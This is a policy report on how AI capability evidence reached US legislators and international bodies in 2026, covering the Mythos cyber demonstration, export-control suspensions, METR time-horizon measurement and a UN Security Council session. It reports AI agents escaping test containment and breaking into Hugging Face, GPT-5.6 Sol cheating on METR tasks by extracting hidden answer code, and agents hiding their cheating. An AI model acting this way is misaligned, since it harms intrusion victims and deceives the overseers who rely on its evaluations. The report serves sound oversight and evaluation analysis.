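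In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching the version of Mythos that the institute tested in April. A member of Congress who saw only Anthropic's demonstration would not know that a competitor's model could do this too.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which collects the public evidence up to June, distinguishes between finding a flaw in software and building an attack that uses it, two skills that a demonstration like Anthropic's combines. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building attacks, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws is less clear. Companies using Mythos reported many more serious flaws that spring, but they were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use.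 Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

After the demonstration, Garbarino hoped that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, could use Mythos to check those networks for flaws. This relies mostly on skill at finding flaws, so earlier models might have done a good part of the job. But Epoch AI thinks Mythos raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, which saves time for the people who fix them.

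### The order of 2 June and the suspension of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

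The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing. Another part of the order directs CISA to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

"Frontier" already had two meanings, the most capable models and the most dangerous ones. The order adds a third, which depends on a secret test. A legislator without a clearance could know exactly what a model does and still not know whether it is a covered frontier model.

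Ten days later the Commerce Department, acting under a different law, used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Because the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an account by five senators published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). The senators write that the reason for the order was undisclosed at first and later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

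Congress learned little about this while it was happening, and members of the House could not find out why the government had switched off Mythos Preview's successor. On 18 June, five weeks after Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview to a House committee, a group of House members wrote to Commerce to ask who would decide when the models could return and whether other developers had received similar letters. They said they would welcome a briefing, classified if necessary, according to the letter on Representative Liccardo's website (2026).

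OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration. The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* reports that the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release after weeks of government testing. On 9 July, Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but he did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*).

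A version of GPT-5.6 was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face that month. This doesn't prove that the government's testing was poor, because the testers may have known that the model was good at hacking, and the escape happened in OpenAI's own test environment. But outsiders can't tell whether the testers missed something without a public account of what they examined.

The administration announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but did not publish it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft and sent edits, according to a Politico report cited in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026).

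In the senators' letter, which has the same date, Democrats Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They accepted that the administration may have been responding to real dangers, but argued that customers who cannot predict when an American model will disappear will turn to Chinese ones. They asked for the standards, the legal powers, the officials responsible and a way for companies to appeal, and they wanted Congress to put the process into law.

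Their argument about China is probably the weakest part. Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that the unpredictability made matters worse. The complaint about secrecy does not depend on the argument about China.

### What followed the briefings and what they caused

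Very little of this policy can be traced to a briefing, though much of it came after one. The clearest link is to the push to get Mythos for CISA. Just after watching the model demonstrated, Garbarino told Nickel and Miller that it "would be great if we could use it in our government service". His remark is direct evidence that the demonstration strengthened his view, and perhaps created it. Whether CISA got the model as a result is not public.

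Other apparent effects of the demonstration don't fit the dates. A bipartisan group of 35 House members, led by Bob Latta, asked the National Cyber Director for a joint plan with industry and wider defensive access to tools such as Mythos. MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026) reported the letter late in the evening of 13 May, Washington time, hours after the demonstration. Collecting 35 signatures from two parties usually takes days, so the letter was almost certainly circulating before Anthropic arrived. Press coverage alone had already prompted some members to act. In April, Representative George Whitesides and colleagues wrote to the Pentagon after reading about Mythos, according to a page from his office.

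It is harder to judge whether the demonstration influenced the executive order. The order covers the subjects the committee had discussed, and Garbarino welcomed the role it gives CISA. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that Politico published a nearly identical draft on 22 May, so a complete text existed within nine days of the demonstration. The White House also had better sources than a House committee. OpenAI had briefed the White House in April, and the NSA was reportedly already using Mythos. The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had briefed Warner and the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee on the model. Because officials had these other sources, the order would probably have been the same without the closed session in May.

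Nothing links the June suspension to the demonstration either. If the senators are right about the jailbreak, a discovery about a newer model's safeguards caused the suspension.

The briefings spread a sense of urgency about China, along with inconsistent estimates of how far behind it is. In May Garbarino said China could be only six to 12 months behind. In July McCaul put the gap at three to five months, on the day of a closed war game in which members responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks. But in his statement in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he said that China is "no longer months behind us". He gave no source for either claim. Nobody seems to have asked which of the three versions was right, perhaps because they all support acting quickly.

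### What the companies wanted

Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon when it showed Mythos to the committee. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its Claude models in certain ways. An unnamed person quoted in GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* said members asked whether the dispute was affecting the government's use of Mythos. The demonstration left the chairman wanting the model for CISA, which was useful to Anthropic during the dispute, whether or not the company intended it.

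The same person said that members discussed keeping advanced chips from China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours tighter chip controls, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he called for them again in July, along with mandatory safety testing. The committee hardly needed Anthropic to prompt the discussion, since it had opened its own investigation of Chinese AI in April.

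OpenAI wanted different rules. In June Altman asked Congress to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement that developers get approval before they release a model, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). Under that arrangement the government could learn that a model was dangerous but have no power to stop its release. In late July Altman told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, which could include almost any kind of rule. Axios describes him as trying to take both sides in the argument over regulation.

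The two companies' positions are closer than they sound. A law could require testing, as Amodei wants, without letting the government block a release, which is Altman's concern. Legislators who met the companies separately might not have noticed this common ground.

Marketing does not fully explain the Mythos demonstration. Telling officials that your product is dangerous can backfire, and Anthropic lost its two newest models for up to 18 days when the government decided that one danger was too great. The company also knew things about Mythos in April that almost nobody else did. A committee that refused to hear from interested parties would have had to wait for the British institute, which itself depends on the companies for access.

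The conflict of interest lies mostly in selection, because Anthropic chose which skill to demonstrate, which target to use, and what to say about the failures. Members could have corrected for much of this by asking how many attempts had failed, what each attempt cost, and how an older model did on the same task.

### Private briefings or sworn testimony

The companies have said little about why they brief in private. Anthropic described its April briefing only as part of "ongoing engagement" with congressional staff. One plausible reason is that a public demonstration of a working attack could teach it to others. A company may also need to warn officials about a model before it is ready to announce it. Members also behave differently in private. Garbarino said his committee's private meetings with industry had drawn great participation from both parties, and reporters had to leave the room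 at McCaul's war game so that people could speak more candidly.

Public hearings have other advantages. Five months before Graham led the closed demonstration, he testified at an open hearing of two of the committee's subcommittees, alongside witnesses from Google and two other firms. The committee had asked Anthropic to testify because the company had reported a largely automated Chinese hacking campaign. Graham had to file a disclosure form naming the company he represented and listing any federal contracts and any payments from foreign governments over the previous three years (Graham, 2025). No such form is public for the May session. Thompson, Ogles and Ramirez could also have read a transcript of an open hearing, but after the demonstration they had to rely on other people's memories.

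After the break-in at Hugging Face, the committee again sought a private briefing, which Ogles, a Republican, and Ramirez, a Democrat, requested from Altman on 31 July. In their letter, they complained that OpenAI had seemingly failed to notice in real time what its models were doing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). The day before, Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

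On 10 August Ramirez and 18 other House Democrats made a stronger request, writing to Speaker Mike Johnson to call for immediate open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath and the public would hear from independent experts (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They point out that Anthropic had failed to detect its models' attacks for months. They also blame Congress, which they say has "completely failed" to respond to the threats from AI.

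House Democrats, as the minority party, can't summon anyone because Johnson and the Republican committee chairmen control hearings. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reports that Johnson had met Altman in June and called the conversation very good and productive. Greg Casar and colleagues also wrote directly to OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. They asked OpenAI 23 questions, including whether the models it previews at the White House belong to the same family as the ones that escaped, and complained that neither company had released its logs.

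The logs may be more useful than sworn testimony. An oath makes lying riskier, but it doesn't help when a witness doesn't know the answer, and the July incidents showed that companies can be unaware of what their own models are doing. Altman's answer, "there could be, yeah," would have been truthful under oath. The Next Web argues that every fact Congress was asking about had come from the companies. That is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face, the victim, used its own records to report the intrusion five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility.

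Some of the full logs can't be made public because they would show how to repeat the attacks. But Congress could have independent specialists read them in confidence and testify openly about what they found. This would protect the dangerous details and still give members someone other than the company to question. Similarly, the fourth question to the administration in the Gillibrand letter is whether outside experts may take part in the government's classified tests, and under what legal authority.

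## Explaining capability to officials: METR's time horizon and the International AI Safety Report

A live demonstration shows members of Congress what a model did once. Officials also need to know how capable the best models are in general and how fast they are improving, and they can't wait for researchers to agree on what AGI means. METR's time horizon and the International AI Safety Report are two well-known attempts to inform them without relying on that term. The time horizon is a single number, the length of task that a model can complete. The report is a long review of the research by a panel of scientists, whose leaders also use METR's kind of number.

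### How METR gets the number

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Long-term trends in AI capability had been hard to draw because benchmarks saturated quickly and nobody could compare the old scores with those on their harder replacements. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR put tasks from several tests on one scale by measuring how long a human expert needs for each. The easiest tasks took a software developer between one and 30 seconds. The hardest included research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours.

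METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses estimates.

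The model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools and work through the problem step by step. Automatic checks and human reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. The exponent b determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, whatever the value of b.

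On its original set of tasks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 289 minutes for 50 percent success and 27 minutes for 80 percent. The chance of success on a task of t minutes is modeled as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50 percent horizon. At 80 percent, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so b = ln 4/ln(289/27), or about 0.58. For an eight-hour (480-minute) task, (480/289)^0.58 is about 1.35, so the chance of success is 1/2.35, or about 43 percent.

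| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds, on this curve |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This table is only an illustration from two published points. METR (2026) has since corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The first and last rows are the least trustworthy. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. It also had few tasks that take a person several days.

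The curve is much flatter than most people would guess. It implies that Opus 4.5 completes four in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes, and more than two in five that take a full working day. An official who hears "almost five hours" may instead imagine a cutoff between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, not the model's chance of completing each one. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with the tasks in the last group.

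### Four ways to misread it

The hours in a five-hour time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. They are easily misread as the time a model can work alone. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a five-hour task in one hour. Another model might run all night without achieving anything.

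People also tend to misread the horizon as the length of task a model can complete reliably. An employer who needs four successes out of five should use the 27-minute horizon, not the 289-minute one, and many jobs need a much higher success rate than that.

A third mistake is to treat the tasks as a sample of all work. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and a computer can score the answers. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with horizons of different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within software, METR compares AI with a skilled newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, who would need longer than a colleague familiar with the project. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that real workplace tasks depend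 on other tasks and other people, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

The fourth concerns AGI. Second Thoughts complained in 2025 that many readers took METR's study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study contains little about AGI. To predict a date for AGI from the trend in the length of programming tasks, someone would first have to decide how long a task AGI must be able to complete, and explain why programming should represent everything else.

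These mistakes matter because the chart has spread widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, Zhengdong Wang, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". METR has tried to correct the misreadings, and one of the original study's main authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision.

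### How precise the number is

METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, or from under two hours to about 21 hours. Quoting 289 minutes without the interval makes the estimate seem far more precise than it is.

The choice of tasks can also change the estimate. When METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6, though the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131, which made progress look faster. The revision was reasonable, since METR considers the new suite better overall and most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. But an official who compared a figure from December with one from February could easily have mistaken the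 effect of the new tasks for a change in AI capability.

The suite is weakest on long tasks. It has 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest have estimated times. The original version also had few shorter tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique, counted only 14 that take between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were advancing during 2025. It argues that nobody should draw large conclusions about AGI or competition with China from 14 samples. That objection is right about comparisons between individual models but less damaging to the long-term trend. The trend covers horizons from seconds to hours, so an error in one part of that range would have to be enormous to remove it.

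By April 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. The 12-hour estimate was twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit, and nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real.

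### When cheating changes the answer: GPT-5.6 Sol

The problem was much worse by June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed how the final tests would work. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

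| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the range in the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. The suite also has few tasks this long. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

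The row an official should use depends on the question. A department that wants to buy the model should count cheating as failure, because it would be paying for work that only appears to be done. Someone worried about AI systems that get round their restrictions has good reason to look at the cheating itself, which can't be seen in any row because each gives only a single time horizon.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Because the independent measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR disclosed this, along with a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on private information. OpenAI did not use this power to change METR's conclusions.

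### METR's measurements since September 2026

For its capability tests of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five difficult tasks over ten working days rather than relying on the 228-task suite. It asked a narrower question, whether AI was already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic or would do so with the new model. This is closer to what a government worried about an intelligence explosion needs to know, but harder to show on a chart.

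The time horizon came up again on 20 November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

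Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. These figures have passed through two publications and should be treated with some care. METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, but both Faisal and Newsroom America write that it showed one every four. Readers of either article would think the pace had hardly changed since March 2025, although the new figure, if it is right, means the pace has nearly doubled.

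OpenAI's records of its own research suggest that AI agents are less able to replace staff than a time horizon of a working week might imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own in October succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So OpenAI's agents probably succeed about half the time on tasks of a few hours, less than a tenth of a working week. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

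Naam concludes from this kind of data, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart and forecasts that extend it dramatically overestimate what AI can do in real research. He is right that officials can't assume that the hours measured in one setting apply in the other. His case against the trend is weaker, because success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks also rose very fast, from 13 to 35 percent between March and October. METR had warned from the start that its agents did worse on messier tasks, so only the size of the gap is new. OpenAI's figures are also the company's estimates about its own products, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

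### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has room to explain all these qualifications. Governments asked for it at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the independent experts who write the report decide what it says. More than 100 experts contributed to the second annual edition, published in February 2026.

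*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) lists 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD as backers of the International AI Safety Report. A government can back the report without accepting every finding, which makes it easier for countries with very different policies to take part. But a minister can also praise the report without acting on it.

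The International AI Safety Report mostly avoids the argument over AGI by focusing on "general-purpose AI", which already exists. It does define AGI, in wording that California's report on frontier AI borrowed, but readers can follow its discussion of cyberattacks or fraud without deciding whether AGI is near. Advocates of dropping AGI as a policy term recommend roughly this approach.

California's use of the definition is a modest but specific result for a report backed by 30 governments, and a shared definition is a large part of what an international report can offer. That use doesn't show that the report changed what California decided to do.

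The 2026 edition gives a range for progress up to 2030, from a plateau to "rapid acceleration". A politician who wants to know how many data centres to approve will find this frustrating, but experts who look at the same data do disagree this widely. A single line on a chart hides that disagreement because it leads readers to extend the trend.

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to treat such a range as a set of scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasts that estimate how likely an event is under different policies. An official who is told only that an event has a 20 percent chance can't tell whether a particular decision would change that. They include time horizons among the indicators that governments might follow, but prefer combining several imperfect signals to relying on one.

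### What a shorter version loses

Few ministers will read the whole report, so the shorter accounts matter more. Bengio and colleagues summarized METR's number in an October 2025 article introducing the report's first update. They wrote that between January and August, the length of software engineering and related research tasks that the best systems could complete "with 50% reliability" had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

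This sentence is careful to keep both the success rate and the type of work, but it omits the uncertainty and identifies METR's work only as "one study". The two-hour figure matches METR's estimate for GPT-5, which had an interval of 68 to 281 minutes. Three months later, METR's new task suite raised the same model's horizon to more than three and a half hours, so an official who had put "over two hours" in a speech would have been out of date even without a new model.

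Other results in the article, by contrast, were easy to underrate. Leading systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 percent that year. This was a big improvement, but a newcomer might think 25 percent is a failing grade. Hours are easier to understand than scores on an unfamiliar exam, which helps explain both the popularity of METR's chart and how often people misread it.

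The article is also more definite about the future than the range in the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues wrote that recent advances, which came largely from better techniques rather than larger training runs, suggested that capabilities were more likely to keep improving than to plateau. The two statements are compatible, since a plateau can be possible but less likely than continued improvement. An official who read only the range would miss the article's judgement about which outcome is more likely.

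Fox's non-technical, policy-oriented explanation, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls the chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. An official who sees the same trend in METR's chart, the report and a newspaper may therefore think three sources have confirmed it, when all three depend on one set of tasks.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, is also written for governments. It comes from a programme led by Zeng Yi, an AI researcher in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Its list of key terms has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. The report defines frontier AI by capability, without a threshold for computing power, and includes specialised systems and robots as well as general-purpose models. A Chinese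 and a British official could therefore agree to regulate "frontier AI" but mean different systems.

The World Internet Conference says its report leaves out some topics, chiefly military uses. On catastrophic risks, it says that researchers do not sufficiently understand the conditions that could trigger them. The summary is more specific about governments than about AI systems. It assesses the preparedness of 24 countries on 22 indicators and finds that fewer than 30 percent have relatively stable arrangements for matters such as reporting incidents. A minister could act on that finding now without knowing how AI will progress.

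### Putting probability into words

Climate scientists have faced the same difficulty for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, reports experiments in 24 countries and 17 languages in which members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities these terms conveyed. Their estimates were closer to 50 percent than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought the estimates closer to the official meaning.

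The participants were not ministers and the sentences were about the climate, but there is little reason to think that officials would do much better with words alone, and the remedy adds only a few characters per sentence. Reports on AI often use words such as "plausible" without a numerical scale, which leaves readers even more room to supply their own probability. For many questions about AI nobody has a defensible number, but report writers could at least say so, and say which of several outcomes they consider more likely.

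*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines how to state confidence in a safety case to an executive or regulator who has to approve an AI system and may have little technical training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It usually ends in a plain claim, such as "releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and the reader needs to know how far to trust that claim.

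Confidence in an argument falls quickly as the argument gets longer. Barrett and colleagues examined one small piece of a safety case, the claim that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim has seven parts, all of which must hold. If they are independent, being 95 percent confident in the whole requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each part, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 90 percent confidence in each, the total is only 48 percent. A reviewer could find every step convincing and still have no good reason to believe the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues caution that real claims are seldom independent and that other kinds of argument might do better.

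METR reports its time horizon with two percentages that are easy to confuse. The 50 percent in "50 percent time horizon" is the model's success rate, while the 95 percent confidence interval describes the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the horizon. A reader who sees both in one sentence could well conclude, wrongly, that the model is 95 percent reliable.

For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend plain language, definitions of words such as "unacceptable", and a diagram that shows separately how good the evidence is, how sound the argument is, how far independent experts agree, and how confident the authors are, expressed as a number. Separating these is useful because a single grade would hide cases like GPT-5.6 Sol, where the evidence would score badly even though METR was fairly sure of its overall judgement.

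Their general preference for pictures over text is harder to accept here. METR's chart is clear and attractive, but people constantly misread it, partly because the dots are much more noticeable than the uncertainty. Lee had to hover over the dot for Opus 4.6 to find its interval of five to 66 hours.

Barrett and colleagues also advise describing risks negatively, as a 10 percent chance of harm rather than a 90 percent chance of no harm, because a positive description can encourage people to take risks. With AI capabilities, the negative description isn't always obvious. "Fails half the time" would worry a department that wants to use a model for its accounts, but it would reassure one that fears the same model's ability to hack. A briefer who always chose the more alarming description would be campaigning. A briefer can avoid this choice by giving both the successes and the failures out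 of 100 attempts.

Their best suggestion is to test the material on its intended audience, in a randomised trial run by people who did not design the material. METR's chart would be a good one to test. Half of a group of officials could see the chart, and the other half could read a sentence such as "On self-contained computing tasks that take a skilled newcomer about five hours, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds about half the time, though the true length could be anywhere from two to 21 hours." Both groups would then say whether the model can work alone for five hours, whether they would trust it with a five-hour task, and whether the result applies to a job like their own.

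## AI company heads at the UN Security Council, September 2026

Bengio's safety report and METR's chart mostly reach governments as documents. On 23 September 2026, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke directly to a session of the UN Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security. France called the meeting during the General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders, and the British and French foreign ministers took part.

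In *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the meeting was the Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. She also reports that Hugging Face, the target of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, counted about 17,600 actions by those agents over five days. The heads of both companies spoke to the Council.

### What the four speakers said

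Altman told the Council that AI could lead to "a new Renaissance of creativity and discovery" or to the "upheaval and disarray" of another Industrial Revolution, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He said AI progress could go very badly if people lost control of the future to AI, or if one person, company or country used the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. The pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports that he asked for governments accountable to their people to set standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. The day before, an OpenAI executive had told reporters that Altman would urge leaders to adopt shared benchmarks for capabilities and companies' safeguards, according to a Reuters preview in The Standard.

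Amodei also named two dangers, misuse of AI models and loss of control over them. He called AI the most important security issue facing the world. He made the most detailed requests, which Zee News lists. He wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for ways to verify what models can do and whether states keep their commitments, common standards for testing, and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents.

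His evidence was the speed of progress. Four years earlier, he said, AI could barely write a line of code, and now it wrote most of Anthropic's code and was solving famous open problems in mathematics. If that continued for a year or two, perhaps less, the result would be what he calls a country of geniuses in data centres. The phrase comes with no test for telling when such a country exists. Both examples come from fields where a computer can often check the answer, so they are weaker evidence of how soon AI will match experts at laboratory biology or running a ministry.

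Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been attacked, wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. He thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers could have an advantage over defenders, or a few companies and countries could have one over everyone else. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Safeguards can therefore hinder defenders, a drawback the other speakers had less reason to mention. Delangue concluded that open-source models are important for correcting the imbalance, but attackers can download them too, and Hugging Face has a business interest in promoting them because it hosts them.

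Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025, cited incidents from that summer. He said agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide their cheating, "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He called for licensing of frontier AI and told ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". The incidents are good evidence that the dangers are real, because they show agents acting against their instructions and harming outsiders. But five days inside one company's systems are not enough to predict how soon a much larger failure might come.

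Few speakers in the Council used the word "superintelligence". Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, name the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as one who did. The briefers talked about losing control, which diplomats can discuss without arguing over how to define AGI. But "loss of control" is just as vague. It can mean an agent that escapes from a test and does damage for a week, or a system that people can never switch off again. Only the first has happened, but a minister who hears one phrase for both may take evidence of the first as proof that the second is near.

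Press reports also differed on how frightening the session had been. Amodei said that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly". The headline on Borenstein and Peltz's article omits that condition and attributes the warning to the "heads of AI firms" in general. Zee News reported that neither Altman nor Amodei had endorsed a doomsday scenario. Delangue had complained to the Council that "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" in this sort of coverage had stoked public fear after the attack on his company.

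### What each framing asks of a government

The speakers agreed on many of the facts but described different problems, and a government could respond differently to each.

| Speaker | Framing | What it asks a government to do | The cheapest response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A choice between renaissance and upheaval | Set standards democratically and prevent a concentration of power | Publish a set of principles |
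| Amodei | A risk to humanity as a whole | Treat AI as a security matter, with bans, verification, tests and notification | Sign only the ban on AI-made biological weapons |
| Delangue | Unequal access to powerful AI | Require disclosure of incidents and support open models | Praise open source |
| Bengio | A race that the companies choose to run | License the most powerful systems | Ask the companies for another pledge |

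Altman's framing is the hardest to disagree with, because nobody favours upheaval and disarray. It is also the easiest to satisfy, since a finance minister who sees AI mainly as a source of growth could accept the whole speech without changing anything. But it does put jobs, education and political power on the agenda, and these tend to get less attention in the other framings.

Amodei argued that the risks were grave enough for the Council, not only for economy or technology ministries. Involving the Council would bring in officials who know how to negotiate and verify agreements between rivals. His first proposal, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, would probably achieve the least by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention has outlawed developing these weapons by any means since the 1970s, so the ban would mostly repeat an existing promise. The convention has no inspection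 system, and there is not yet an agreed way to inspect an AI model either. The ban would therefore need his second proposal, verification, to be worthwhile.

Bengio wanted governments to stop accepting the companies' excuse that they would slow down if they could. He said that "they can" and that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of choices the companies make.

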